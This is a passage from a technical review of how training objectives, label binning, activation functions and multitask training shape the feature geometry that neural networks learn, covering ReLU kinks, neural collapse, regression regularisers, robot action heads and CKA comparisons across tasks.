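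This is consistent with regression still failing with 10,000 hidden units, but only loosely, because Stewart and colleagues used a standard random initialisation, while the theory assumes a very small one. Early alignment also occurs in classification, where some proofs that hidden units become sparse build on it, according to Liang and colleagues. Early alignment alone therefore does not explain why the classifiers fitted the small triangles.

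### Networks with more layers

When Stewart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 250 units, on the same triangles with squared error, none of its ten runs showed the earlier underfitting. This network had about eight times as many weights as the network with one hidden layer, so depth may not be the only reason. Still, the result makes the earlier experiment weak evidence about networks of ordinary depth.

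Part of the kink analysis extends to deeper networks. In *A Library of Mirrors*, Zeger, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the best possible weights for one-dimensional data when weight decay applies to everything except the offsets. For two layers, the quantity being minimized is the same as in the simplified problems above, and the kinks can again be at the training inputs. If a deeper ReLU network consists of parallel chains with one unit per layer, the kinks stay at the training inputs, and layers beyond the third add no new shapes.

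Widening each chain of a three-layer network to two units in the middle lets kinks also appear at mirror images of the data. If 0 and 1 are training inputs, for example, a kink can appear at 2, the reflection of 0 across 1. Zeger and colleagues found such kinks in networks they trained with Adam. *Black Boxes and Looking Glasses* (2024) extends the approach to deep narrow networks with inputs of any dimension, where features can contain reflections of reflections.

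The result of Zeger and colleagues holds for squared error and for a wide class of other convex losses. The loss and targets determine which shapes a network uses from those its depth and width make available. Zeger and colleagues analysed only networks with one output, so their result does not provide a direct comparison between regression and a classifier with 50 outputs.

Liang and colleagues also study two-layer networks, but they allow any number of inputs and analyse the training itself. Their networks are very wide and are trained for regression with squared error, weight decay and a small amount of added noise. As the noise vanishes, the hidden units collapse onto finitely many directions. The upper bound on their number depends on how many ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, not on the targets. This confirms that regression can produce sparse hidden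 units under broad conditions, but the bound is much looser than $R_{\text{reg}}$, which also uses the targets.

Their result also weakens the claim that kinks lie on the data. In the one-dimensional case they build on, there can be up to three kinks between neighbouring training inputs. That line of work applies weight decay to the offsets as well as the weights, which may explain part of the difference. The review *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extensions of early alignment beyond two layers as "widely open".

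### Tanh and ReLU on the same task

The kinks come from the ReLU hidden units. A tanh unit instead has a smooth S-shaped response that levels off at $-1$ and 1. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared the two kinds of unit in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, keeping the labels and the loss fixed.

Their simplest task has four clusters of inputs at random positions, two labeled 0 and two labeled 1. They trained networks with one hidden layer using cross-entropy. With the same kernel alignment that CKA uses, they measured how closely the similarities between features matched those between labels and those between inputs.

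The tanh networks took on the geometry of the labels, while the ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' geometry. Both separated the two labels well. The researchers also tested whether a linear classifier could recover other groupings of the four clusters from the features. This became easier during training in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks, which were discarding differences between clusters with the same label.

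The gradient explains why. For a hidden unit with input weights $w$ and activation function $g$, each step changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_i\epsilon_i\,g'(w\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the prediction error on example $i$ multiplied by the unit's output weight. For a ReLU, $g'$ is 1 if the example activates the unit and 0 otherwise. A unit that starts out responding to one cluster is therefore updated only by the examples that activate it, and becomes more specialised. For tanh, $g'$ is small wherever the response is already strong in either direction. The largest updates come from the examples to which the unit does not yet respond strongly, which evens out its responses within each class.

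To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU at 1, so that it levelled off at the top as well as the bottom. Networks with the capped function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off on both sides therefore matters more than the shape near zero.

What the hidden units learn also depends on how the inputs are arranged and how noisy they are. When no straight boundary could separate the labels, neither kind of network took on the label geometry in its single hidden layer. Enough noise in the training inputs made tanh networks switch abruptly to features that kept the input geometry.

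The contrast also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers, where the last layer followed the labels more closely with tanh, especially on a harder task. Alleman and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with the ten classes paired into five labels. The effect was in the same direction, but its size varied.

These experiments all used cross-entropy, but the contrast does not depend on that loss. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived a similar contrast for squared error. They considered objects with two binary properties, such as shape and colour, and asked whether the direction from circles to squares in feature space is the same for red and blue objects. The cosine $\alpha$ between the two directions is 1 when they are parallel.

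In a network with one linear hidden layer, the final value is

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ compares two kinds of variation in the inputs. It is the strength of the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. The quantity $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the targets. If the targets encode shape and colour separately, $\nu_y=0$ and $\alpha=1$ for any inputs. An S-shaped activation similar to tanh stays close to this rule under suitable scaling. With ReLU and such targets, $\alpha$ reaches 1 only if $\nu_x\le1$. As $\nu_x$ increases beyond that, $\alpha$ falls towards $-1$, even though the targets have not changed. The ReLU result assumes an infinitely wide hidden layer and symmetric data.

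An activation function can therefore determine whether a layer keeps or discards differences within a class, which is one of the main properties that theories of classification and regression are meant to predict. This makes architecture a serious alternative to the objective as an explanation for geometry. Neither study tests different activation functions under both objectives, so they do not show whether the activation function or the objective has the larger effect. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives an extreme case of the architecture's influence. For three inputs, one midway between the other two, it constructs a pattern of similarities that no ReLU network can positively align with, whatever its weights.

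Depth shifts the balance towards the targets. For a linear network with $L$ hidden layers, Yang and colleagues show that the last hidden layer ends at

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha=\frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x+\frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y$$

where $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the cosines in the raw inputs and targets. If $\alpha_x=0$ and $\alpha_y=0.9$, one hidden layer gives 0.63 and four give 0.83. Small ResNets trained on images of coloured shapes agreed with the direction of this prediction: the cosine rose with the depth of the network, and from early to late layers within it. A result from a single hidden layer, like the kink analysis, may therefore understate how closely the last layer of a deep network follows its targets.

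## What happens when a continuous target is cut into bins

If the last-layer features of a deep network closely follow its targets, then encoding the same targets differently should rearrange those features. Binning is the closest available test of this because it changes neither the inputs nor the quantity behind the labels, such as a person's age or the distance from a camera. Any difference between a network trained on the bins and one trained on the continuous values therefore cannot come from the data. However, binning changes the label code, the loss and the number of outputs together.

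### What full collapse would cost

Suppose the targets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and a classifier learns to name one of ten equal bins. If its features collapse completely, every example in a bin has the same features, so any readout of them, linear or not, gives one value for the whole bin. The best value is the bin's centre. The errors then fill a width of 0.1 evenly, and their root mean square is

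$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{12}}\approx0.029$$

If targets spread uniformly over $[0, 1]$ are cut into $K$ equal bins and each bin collapses to a single point, the root-mean-square error in recovering the target is at least $1/(K\sqrt{12})$. With ten bins, this minimum is about 0.029, compared with a standard deviation of 0.289 for the targets, so the collapsed bins can still preserve 99% of the target variance.

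With ten-year age brackets and ages spread evenly within them, the mean absolute error could not fall below 2.5 years. The age estimators of Paplhám and Franc had errors more than twice as large, so this limit would be hard to notice. For AgeDB's thirty-year bracket, the limit would be 7.5 years.

The error floor is strict only when the features within each bin collapse exactly. If they still vary in order of the target, but by only a hundredth of the distance between bins, the usual measures would show almost complete collapse, yet a readout could enlarge the remaining variation and recover the target. Checking whether the information is gone requires fitting a probe to the position within the bin and testing it on new examples. The floor also depends on the readout. Reporting the centre of the most probable bin has the same floor regardless of the features, while averaging the bin centres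 weighted by probability can go below it if the probabilities vary within a bin.

### Spread and order

*Improving Deep Regression with Ordinal Entropy* argues that classification spreads features out, while squared error keeps them close together and in order. The argument uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a random quantity is. The information that features $Z$ carry about targets $Y$ is

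$$I(Z;Y)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid Y)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of all the features and $H(Z\mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains among examples with the same target. The information grows if the whole cloud spreads out, or if examples with the same target draw together.

For cross-entropy, the paper relies on an earlier result that splits an approximation of the loss into two parts. One part pulls the features of a class together, and the other pushes the classes apart. For squared error, it replaces each target with the centre of a narrow bin. If $z_c$ is the point that stands for that bin in feature space and the output weights $w$ have length 1, the error on one example is

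$$\big(w\cdot(z-z_c)\big)^2=\lVert z-z_c\rVert^2\cos^2\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between $w$ and $z-z_c$. The proof treats $\cos\phi$ as fixed and assumes a Gaussian spread around each centre. Minimising squared error then amounts to shrinking $\lVert z-z_c\rVert$, which lowers $H(Z\mid Y)$. Nothing in the loss rewards a larger $H(Z)$.

The argument depends mostly on the angle being fixed, an assumption that is hard to defend. Features can move apart perpendicular to $w$, which changes $\phi$ but not the loss. Squared error also requires some spread, because when $w$ has length 1, the features must cover the full range of the targets along $w$.

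Full collapse would reverse the comparison. Features at ten points can carry at most $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits about the target, whereas noiseless features on a line can specify it exactly. So the entropy argument at best describes networks that have not collapsed.

The main evidence comes from NYU-Depth-v2, a set of indoor photographs labeled with each pixel's distance from the camera. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 with squared error and two as classifiers on equal-width distance bins. They estimated entropy from the average logarithm of the distances between pixel features. The classifiers' features had higher entropy on both training and test images, even after the researchers scaled every feature vector to length 1. The scaling matters because a network can otherwise raise its entropy just by enlarging its features.

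The evidence for order is weaker. It consists of t-SNE maps, which plot high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. The regression features formed ordered strands, but the maps coloured each point by its predicted distance, which in a regression network is a linear function of the features, so neighbouring points would have similar colours even if the predictions were wrong.

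The paper also proposes an extra loss term for regression, which pushes features apart in proportion to the distance between their targets:

$$L_d=-\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}|y_i-y_j|\,\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

Here $M$ is the number of feature vectors compared, each scaled to length 1. A second term pulls examples with the same target together. On the depth data, ordinary regression had a root mean square error of 0.502. An unweighted version that spreads all features equally did not reduce this error (0.505), but the weighted term lowered it to 0.483, and both terms together lowered it to 0.478. On a synthetic task, learning to integrate a function, equal spreading lowered the mean squared error from 0.0030 to 0.0022, and weighted spreading lowered it to 0.0016.

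### Separate clusters or one band

After studying the spread of the features, Zhang and colleagues studied their shape in a 2024 paper on topology. They contrasted a classifier's separate clusters with regression's connected band. The contrast needs qualifying because a network computes a continuous function, so if one photograph can change gradually into any other, the features form a single connected set under either objective. A classifier's clusters look separate because its features move quickly from one cluster to another as the photograph changes, and few examples fall in between. In a finite sample, whether the features are connected depends on how large a gap counts as a break.

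Under assumptions about the spread of features with the same target, they show that $H(Z\mid Y)$ limits the gap between training and test error, and that the intrinsic dimension of the features limits $H(Z\mid Y)$. They conclude that a regression network should learn features that have as many dimensions as the target and are a continuous deformation of the target's shape. For age, the features should form an unbroken curve. Ten collapsed bins would not meet this requirement, because no continuous deformation turns a line into ten points.

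They tested this with a regulariser, PH-Reg, that matches the dimension of the network's representation and the connections between its nearby points to those of the targets. In one test, a small network received 100 numbers, 96 of them noise, and had to recover a point's three coordinates after training on 100 examples. PH-Reg reduced the mean squared error from 2.99 to 0.61 for points on a rolled-up sheet, and from 0.154 to 0.013 for points on a circle. Lowering the dimension without reference to the targets raised the error on the circle to 0.171. On the depth data, PH-Reg reduced the error from 0.512 to 0.481, about as much as the ordinal entropy terms did. These results support the advice for regression, but every network compared is a regression network, so they do not show whether a binned classifier has a different topology.

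*Improving Deep Regression with Tightness* (Zhang, Yan and Yao, 2025) contradicts part of the entropy argument, which the same first author made two years earlier. In that argument, squared error lowers $H(Z\mid Y)$ and neglects $H(Z)$. The 2025 paper concludes that regression losses do little to lower $H(Z\mid Y)$ either. Its argument, which is more convincing, relies on the gradients instead of the fixed angle. The gradients lie along $w$ for a single output but in several directions for a classifier. In regression, examples with the same target can therefore stay spread out in directions perpendicular to $w$, while cross-entropy keeps moving even examples that the network already classifies correctly.

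The researchers checked this on depth estimation over ten passes through the data. In a network with a two-dimensional last layer, the features moved mainly in a direction almost identical to that of $w$, with a cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.03. The direction of $w$ never differed from its final direction by more than 0.0004. When they cut the distances into ten equal bins and trained a classifier, all ten of its weight vectors turned further than $w$ had. This directly compares binning with regression inside the network, but it tracks the output weights and does not measure how tightly the classifier's features cluster.

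The result is compatible with neural regression collapse, because weight decay can take far more than ten epochs to remove the scatter perpendicular to $w$.

### How well regression keeps order

The tightness paper defines perfect ordinality as a condition on every three examples $i$, $j$ and $k$: if the target of $j$ is at least as close to the target of $i$ as the target of $k$ is, then the features of $j$ must be at least as close to the features of $i$ as the features of $k$ are. If $i$ and $j$ have the same target, their features must therefore be at least as close to each other as the features of $i$ are to those of any third example. When there are third examples with features arbitrarily close to those of $i$, the features of $i$ and $j$ must be identical, so perfect ordinality implies perfect tightness.

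Even a perfect simplex satisfies the definition when the targets are bin centres, because the feature distances between different bins are all equal and the definition allows ties. Rank correlation between feature distances and target distances is a more useful measure, because ties between near and distant bins lower it.

Zhang and colleagues computed this correlation on 1,000 pixels from test photographs and found only 0.35 for ordinary regression, with a standard deviation of 0.14 over ten runs. That undermines the simple view that regression keeps order and classification loses it. The table shows the correlation alongside their errors on versions of AgeDB and the depth data in which some targets are rare.

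| Added to ordinary regression | Age error (years) | Depth error | Rank correlation (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7.80 | 1.477 | 0.35 |
| RankSim, a term that rewards order | 7.62 | 1.522 | 0.60 |
| ordinal entropy | 7.65 | 1.419 | – |
| PH-Reg | 7.32 | 1.450 | – |
| eight copies of the target | 7.67 | 1.367 | 0.47 |
| a term that matches local distances | 7.36 | 1.353 | 0.42 |
| copies and local distances together | 7.28 | 1.321 | 0.61 |

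RankSim and the combined method reach nearly the same rank correlation, but RankSim has a larger depth error than ordinary regression, so better order does not guarantee better predictions. The correlation also depends heavily on the distance measure. RankSim's correlation drops from 0.60 to 0.09 when cosine distance replaces ordinary distance.

The model in the row with eight copies has several outputs, like a classifier, but doesn't use bins. In the unconstrained feature model, the best features would still lie on a line. The researchers found that the eight weight vectors start in different random directions and hardly turn, so they constrain the features in more directions during training. Extra outputs alone are not enough to lower the error, since adding outputs with random noise as their targets raised the age error to 8.00 years.

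### Neighbouring bins in robot policies

A binned classifier loses the order of its bins completely if its features form a simplex. The best evidence on whether this happens with many bins in a large network comes from a study of robots. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) compared four action heads, the parts of a robot's network that produce its movements. All four used the same training data and the same pretrained vision-language model, which has about three billion parameters. Each predicted 24 steps at a time, with seven numbers per step for the position, rotation and grip of the robot's hand. The two discrete heads divided the range of each number into 512 bins of equal width.

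| Head | Loss | How it produces the movement | Success on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous regression | squared error | numbers in one pass | 38.8% |
| continuous flow | squared error on the path from noise to movement | starts from noise and refines it | 52.7% |
| discrete regression | cross-entropy | most probable bin, in one pass | 49.2% |
| discrete flow | cross-entropy | starts from random bins and revises them | 53.9% |

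RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and the figures are averages over five evaluation seeds.

The evidence about order comes from discrete heads trained on data from real two-armed robots. Each bin has its own row in the output weights, which Yi and colleagues call its output embedding. They subtracted the average row, then compared the rows for the 222 bins that occurred often enough. In a simplex, the cosine between any two rows would be very slightly negative. The average cosine between adjacent bins was 0.37 with discrete regression and 0.40 with discrete flow. The most similar bin was a direct neighbour for 88% of bins with discrete regression and 100% with discrete flow.

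The order is local, with similarity falling as bins get farther apart and reaching chance level at about 45 bins. The rows' main direction of variation follows the bin number, with a rank correlation above 0.8, but the first two directions together explain only about a tenth of the variance. Nearby bins resemble each other, while distant bins are about as unrelated as they would be in a simplex, so the arrangement is neither a line nor a simplex.

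In discrete regression, some of this order may come from the loss. Its labels in the RoboCasa runs gave each neighbouring bin about 4.5% of the weight of the correct one, which places the labels of adjacent bins roughly 5% closer together than those of distant bins. Discrete flow used plain cross-entropy, which treats every wrong bin the same, yet its rows were at least as ordered, so its order probably comes from the data. Similar scenes require similar movements, and where several neighbouring bins are plausible, cross-entropy is lowest when they all receive some probability, which is easy to produce with similar rows.

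The assumptions of neural collapse theory fail here, so this result does not refute the theory. The bins are far from equally common, with 290 of the 512 never occurring in the validation sample, and one scene can allow several movements. The rows have 1,536 entries, more than the 511 dimensions that a simplex of 512 bins needs, so a lack of dimensions does not prevent one from forming.

The finding is also about output weights, and the features may be arranged differently. The two arrangements would match at full collapse, but Zhao and colleagues found that AdamW, which Yi and colleagues used for their main robot policies, can leave output weights and class means misaligned. Measuring the average features for each bin would show more directly how the features are arranged.

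### Squared error on bin centres

The success rates measure outputs, which can change a lot while the features stay the same. Discrete regression reached 49.2% with guidance, a decoding step that makes a second prediction without the camera images and instruction, then favours the bins that those inputs made more probable. Without guidance, the same head succeeded 27.1% of the time, well below continuous regression. The weights are identical in both cases, so guidance accounts for the entire 22-point difference. Yi and colleagues did not guide continuous regression because it has no probabilities to sharpen.

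They attribute the low unguided rate to one-pass prediction choosing every coordinate and time step separately. When two movements are plausible, it can mix parts of both. Continuous regression instead averages the two. On held-out data, its planned movements were much too smooth. Their median jerk, a measure of how abruptly the motion changes, was 4% to 29% of the jerk in the demonstrations, depending on the dataset, compared with 29% to 131% for discrete regression.

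With another set of pretrained weights, discrete regression succeeded 55.8% of the time and continuous regression 42.4%. But when Yi and colleagues froze the vision-language model, both succeeded 10.2% of the time. This might mean that binning helps by changing the earlier layers, though a difference would be hard to detect at such low success rates.

In a more controlled, synthetic test, networks had to learn functions of one number, each made of a broad sine wave plus a small, fast component. When the fast component was also a sine wave, continuous regression had a mean squared error about 250 times lower than discrete regression. When it was a square wave, which jumps between two values, discrete regression had the lower error, by a factor of 3.2.

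Yi and colleagues then trained a regression network with a single numerical output to predict the bin centres, using squared error. It behaved like ordinary regression on both functions, so discrete target values alone do not explain classification's advantage on the square wave. The remaining possible explanations are one-hot labels with cross-entropy, the larger output layer, and the choice of the most probable bin. Yi and colleagues favour the last, because the chosen bin can jump even when the scores change smoothly.

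This control measured only outputs, not features. According to the theory, collapsed features for a single numerical target lie on a line, so the bin centres would produce separate clusters in order along it. Discrete target values alone can therefore produce separate clusters.

### Why binning sometimes improves accuracy

Binning does not always help. In one robot study reviewed by Yi and colleagues, parallel bins succeeded 90.2% of the time, while regression with absolute error succeeded 95.3% of the time. A good explanation of the benefit should therefore predict when it appears.

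Pintea, Lin and colleagues, in *A step towards understanding why classification helps regression* (2023), point to uneven data as the reason for the benefit. They kept the squared error and added a classification loss through an extra output layer, which they removed after training. Their final networks therefore have the same single output as ordinary regression, so any improvement must come from what the shared layers learned or from the regression weights fitted on top of them, rather than from a better way of converting bins into a number.

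The first experiments used ten random functions of one number, each a sum of two sine waves. The training examples covered the targets evenly in some experiments and unevenly in others, but the test examples were always evenly spread. Adding the classification loss visibly helped when the training coverage was uneven, with or without noise in the targets, and had little effect when it was even. The benefit also depended on tuning the weighting between the two losses. Across a wide range of weightings, the classification loss helped in only about half of the runs.

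Results on photographs fit this pattern. On depth data with rare distances, adding ten bins with roughly equal numbers of examples reduced the error from 1.614 to 1.454, averaged over three runs. The error fell from 2.360 to 2.077 for rare distances but rose from 0.554 to 0.607 for common ones. The overall gain is less certain because when Pintea and colleagues chose the best training stage on the test set, as earlier work had done, the error was 1.499 without the bins and 1.454 with them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

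Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiments. If $q_k$ is the share of training examples in bin $k$ and $p_k$ the predicted probability, the term that separates the loss on uneven data from the loss on even data is approximately

$$\ln q_c-\ln\sum_k p_k\,q_k$$

for the correct bin $c$. If all wrong bins have a probability near zero, this becomes $-\ln p_c$, the cross-entropy. But $p_c$ is then near 1 and the whole term is near zero, so the approximation holds only where there is little left to correct.

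Uneven data also complicates the argument for tighter features. In the age experiments of Zhang and colleagues, combining target copying with local distance matching lowered the error by 1.77 years for rare ages but only 0.28 years for common ones. The improvement might come from tighter features in general or from better treatment of rare targets, and these results don't show which.

Another line of work changes the bins themselves. Stewart, Bach and Berthet (2025), in *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification*, replace the one-hot label with soft bins, which give bin $i$, centred at $c_i$, a weight proportional to

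$$e^{-(y-c_i)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Soft bins restore some of the order between labels, whereas one-hot labels are all equally far apart. If $\sigma$ equals the bin width, the soft labels of bins two steps apart are 1.7 times as far from each other as those of adjacent bins. The ratio is 2.0 at three steps and levels off at 2.1, so the distances reflect only the local order.

In the learned version, the network also learns how to turn targets into probabilities and probabilities back into numbers. Stewart and colleagues report that this reduces error by 25% on average compared with least squares, on a collection of mostly tabular datasets. As a control, they gave a regression network a softmax layer followed by a weighted average, and trained it with squared error on the original targets. This often improved on ordinary regression, though by less than their explicit target encoding did. Part of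 the benefit of classification can therefore come from its output layer, without bins or cross-entropy.

The kink-based explanation from small networks fits some of these results. It predicts the largest benefit in networks with one hidden layer, and Pintea and colleagues, who used two hidden layers, found that adding a classification loss made little difference on evenly covered functions. It does less to explain why the benefit grows with uneven data.

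In the robot experiments, Yi and colleagues found that discrete regression without guidance succeeded 49.8% of the time when every bin had the same number of training examples, compared with 27.1% when every bin had the same width. They have no firm explanation. The gain may come from removing rare classes, as the balanced bins of Pintea and colleagues do, but equal-frequency bins are also narrower where movements are common, which gives the robot finer control where it most often needs it.

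## Experiments that change the training task and keep the network

Instead of relabeling the same property, such as changing ages in years to age brackets, researchers can train a network to predict a different property of the same input, such as an object's distance instead of its category, and keep the rest of the network the same. If the features are still similar, the training objective matters less than the inputs and the architecture. Two such experiments seem to disagree. In image networks, tasks with different losses produced similar features in most layers, but in small language models, tasks with the same loss produced visibly different geometry.

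### Nine losses on the same labels

Changing only the loss gives a baseline for these larger changes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine objectives, including ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing and squared error, while keeping the one-hot labels and the number of outputs the same. They used CKA to compare the layers of 18 networks, two for each objective.

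Most layers were highly similar across networks trained with different losses. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network. In those layers, two networks trained with cross-entropy from different random starting weights were clearly more similar to each other than to a network trained with another loss.

The same group also tested how well the features worked for other tasks. They froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer features to recognise car models. Accuracy was 60.3% for the network trained with cross-entropy and 15.3% for the one trained with squared error, although their ImageNet accuracies were similar (77.0% and 77.2%). When they retrained every layer on the cars, the accuracies were 91.3% and 91.4%. The information about cars missing from the squared-error network's last layer was therefore either still present in earlier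 layers or easy to relearn.

A larger change of objective gives a similar pattern. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes a comparison of supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn from images without human labels. The two kinds of network had very similar intermediate layers, but their final layers differed.

### Distance, rotation and category from the same images

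Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, changed both what the networks predicted and the loss. They trained ResNets on synthetic images of objects from 117 categories. Some networks estimated the object's distance, position or rotation, using squared error. Others classified the object by category or identity, using cross-entropy, and some learned several tasks together. The number of outputs ranged from 1, for distance, to 674, for all the tasks combined. The main runs used 1.3 million images, and a separate test of dataset size used up to 100 million.

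The CKA comparison used ResNet-18. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different tasks had very similar features, often as similar as those of two networks trained on the same task from different random initial weights. That is about the most similarity one could expect. The features diverged in the last layers, most for rotation.

Distance and rotation networks both used squared error, so the choice of loss cannot by itself explain why rotation stood out. Rotation may need more specialised late layers because its effect on the image depends strongly on the object. For example, turning a chair changes the image far more than turning a bottle about its axis. The experiment did not test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

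A distance network and a category network differ in the property they estimate, their loss and their number of outputs. Because all three change together, we cannot tell which difference was responsible where the features diverged. The confound matters less where the features stayed similar, since none of the differences is likely to have had a large effect there unless their effects happened to cancel out.

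Xie and colleagues were mainly interested in the ventral visual stream, a series of primate brain areas that researchers have traditionally studied as a system for recognising objects. They scored each network by how closely its features aligned with neural responses from these areas.

| ResNet-50 | Brain-alignment score |
|---|---|
| untrained | 0.238 |
| distance only | 0.399 |
| category only | 0.412 |
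| all tasks combined | 0.411 |
| trained on ImageNet | 0.430 |

Training a network to estimate a single number produced more than 90% of the improvement in score over an untrained network that training on 117 categories did. Training on every task at once raised the score by only 0.012 over training on distance alone. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the ventral stream developed for categorisation, and the score poorly distinguishes one training objective from another.

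*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained several network designs, including ResNet-50, with finer and coarser labels. According to its title, even very coarse labels led to human-aligned representations, which suggests that alignment does not require many classes.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities between objects in 162 models into a small set of dimensions, some of which are universal, meaning they recur across models. Differences in training objective did not explain why the universal dimensions emerged, and neither did architecture, training data, model size or performance. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted neural activity in macaques and human similarity judgements. This survey covers far more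 models than the experiment on synthetic images, but it compares diverse models instead of changing one factor at a time.

### Why a network learns what its task leaves out

Xie and colleagues attribute part of the similarity to variation in non-target properties. In their images, an object's category, position, distance and rotation all vary, whichever of them is the target. A network trained to predict one of these properties must do so while the others change, and they argue that it learns to represent the others as a result.

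For example, features that help identify an object can also help a network estimate its distance. A toy car 20 centimetres long, seen from one metre away, takes up as much of the image as a four-metre car seen from 20 metres. If every training image showed the same toy, a network could estimate distance from apparent size alone. With many kinds of object, it also needs evidence about which kind the image shows.

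To test their account, Xie and colleagues controlled how much the non-target properties varied in the training images. Networks represented these properties better when they varied more, except in the last two layers of category-trained networks. This exception would make sense if those layers had begun to collapse, since collapse removes differences within a class.

This experiment changed the data directly, so it is better evidence for their account than the CKA scores are. It still explains only part of the similarity. All the networks also processed the same kind of images with the same kind of convolutional layers, which could make their early features similar even if no network had learned anything about the other properties.

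If the account is right, a network trained to identify people from the photographs in AgeDB would also represent age in its middle layers, because the same person appears at very different ages. It would be less likely to do so if each person's photographs all came from one session.

### Seven questions about 5,075 cities

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) kept the loss the same and changed only the task. The data cover 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat map and named by random numbers. A small six-layer transformer is trained only on lines of text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities. It learns to predict each character from those before it and is never given the cities' positions.

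Park trained a separate model from scratch on each of seven tasks:

| Task | Answer | Geometry of the cities after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| distance between two cities | number | threads |
| area of a triangle | number | arcs |
| angle between three cities | number from 0 to 180 | a two-dimensional sheet |
| perimeter of a polygon | number | often a sheet |
| compass direction from one city to another | one of eight directions | separate local clusters |
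| whether a city lies inside the outline of others | true or false | a diffuse cloud |
| whether two line segments cross | true or false | none, because training failed |

All seven tasks use the same cross-entropy loss and the same output layer, which scores about a hundred characters. A numerical answer is therefore a series of classifications, one for each digit, and the loss does not reward an answer for being numerically close. If the correct distance is 769, the answer 770 has two wrong digits and 169 has only one, even though 770 is much closer.

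The features came from the fifth layer, at the end of a city's number and at the punctuation mark after it. At that point the model has not yet received the whole question, so the measurements describe how it represents a city. They do not directly test theories about the features just before an answer.

Almost every model contained the map, despite the differences in shape. Park fitted linear probes to 3,250 cities and tested them on 1,250 others. For every task except crossing, the probes eventually explained nearly all the variance in the cities' coordinates, although some tasks gave cleaner maps than others. Rotating the plots showed that the features differed substantially in directions the probes did not use.

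A small calculation shows how readable coordinates can coexist with different geometry. Suppose one model's features are exactly the two map coordinates, uncorrelated and each with variance 1. A second model has the same two coordinates plus one unrelated direction with variance $e$. The CKA between them is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{2+e^2}}$$

For $e=2.6$ this is 0.48, which matches the lowest value Park reports between single-task models, excluding crossing. A linear probe would still recover the coordinates perfectly from either model.

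Large vision models can also arrange their features differently even when probes read them about equally well. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) fitted probes for continuous physical measurements to eight frozen models. Across all 28 pairs, the CKA between two models was unrelated to the difference in their probes' accuracy (rank correlation 0.03). CLIP and SigLIP 2 had a CKA of only 0.41, but the variance their probes explained differed by less than one percentage point.

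### Numerical and categorical answers

To some extent, Park's four numerical tasks resemble one another and differ from the categorical ones, as we would expect if the type of answer determined the geometry. Among the numerical tasks, angle, perimeter and triangle area gave sheets or arcs, while the categorical tasks of compass direction and the inside test gave clusters or a diffuse cloud. This contrast resembles the one between regression and classification, even though no model was trained with squared error.

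The distance task does not fit this pattern. Its answers are numerical, but its features formed threads, and those features had lower CKA with the features of other tasks in every layer that Park measured. A perimeter is a sum of distances, so the distance and perimeter tasks have closely related formulas. They also have the same type of answer and the same loss, but they led to different shapes. Park does not identify the cause.

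The part of the pattern that fits could also be explained by how much information each answer carries. A true-or-false answer gives at most one bit of information about the cities and a compass direction at most three, while an angle in whole degrees can give up to 7.5. So the categorical models may have had less precise information about where the cities are. Only four numerical and two categorical tasks trained successfully, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of information from that of the type of answer. Models trained on the same task from different random weights also varied considerably.

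### Convergence with more tasks

Park also used these models to test the multitask scaling hypothesis, which is that networks should become more alike as they learn more tasks, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. This is one proposed explanation for reports that large networks with different architectures and training data develop similar features.

Training on two tasks made the models much more alike. In the fifth layer, every pair of two-task models had a CKA above 0.84, including pairs that shared no task, such as a model trained on distance and area and one trained on angle and compass direction. As the number of tasks per model increased, the average CKA between models with no task in common levelled off at about 0.85 by two or three tasks in the last three layers, but was still rising in the third layer. Models trained on the same two tasks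 in different runs also became more consistent, with a CKA of at least 0.89.

Two maps with a CKA of 0.85 can still be visibly different. For example, if a map has equal spread in both directions, doubling its width gives a CKA of 0.86 with the original.

The crossing task failed on its own but succeeded when Park paired it with any other task. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in the features' main directions of variation without a probe.

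Park concludes that the variety of tasks, not just the quantity of data, drives the convergence. The evidence is good but incomplete. Every model trained on 42 million lines in total, but each task had its own million distinct lines, so a two-task model saw twice as many distinct lines as a single-task model, each half as often. A single-task model trained on two million distinct lines would have been a useful control.

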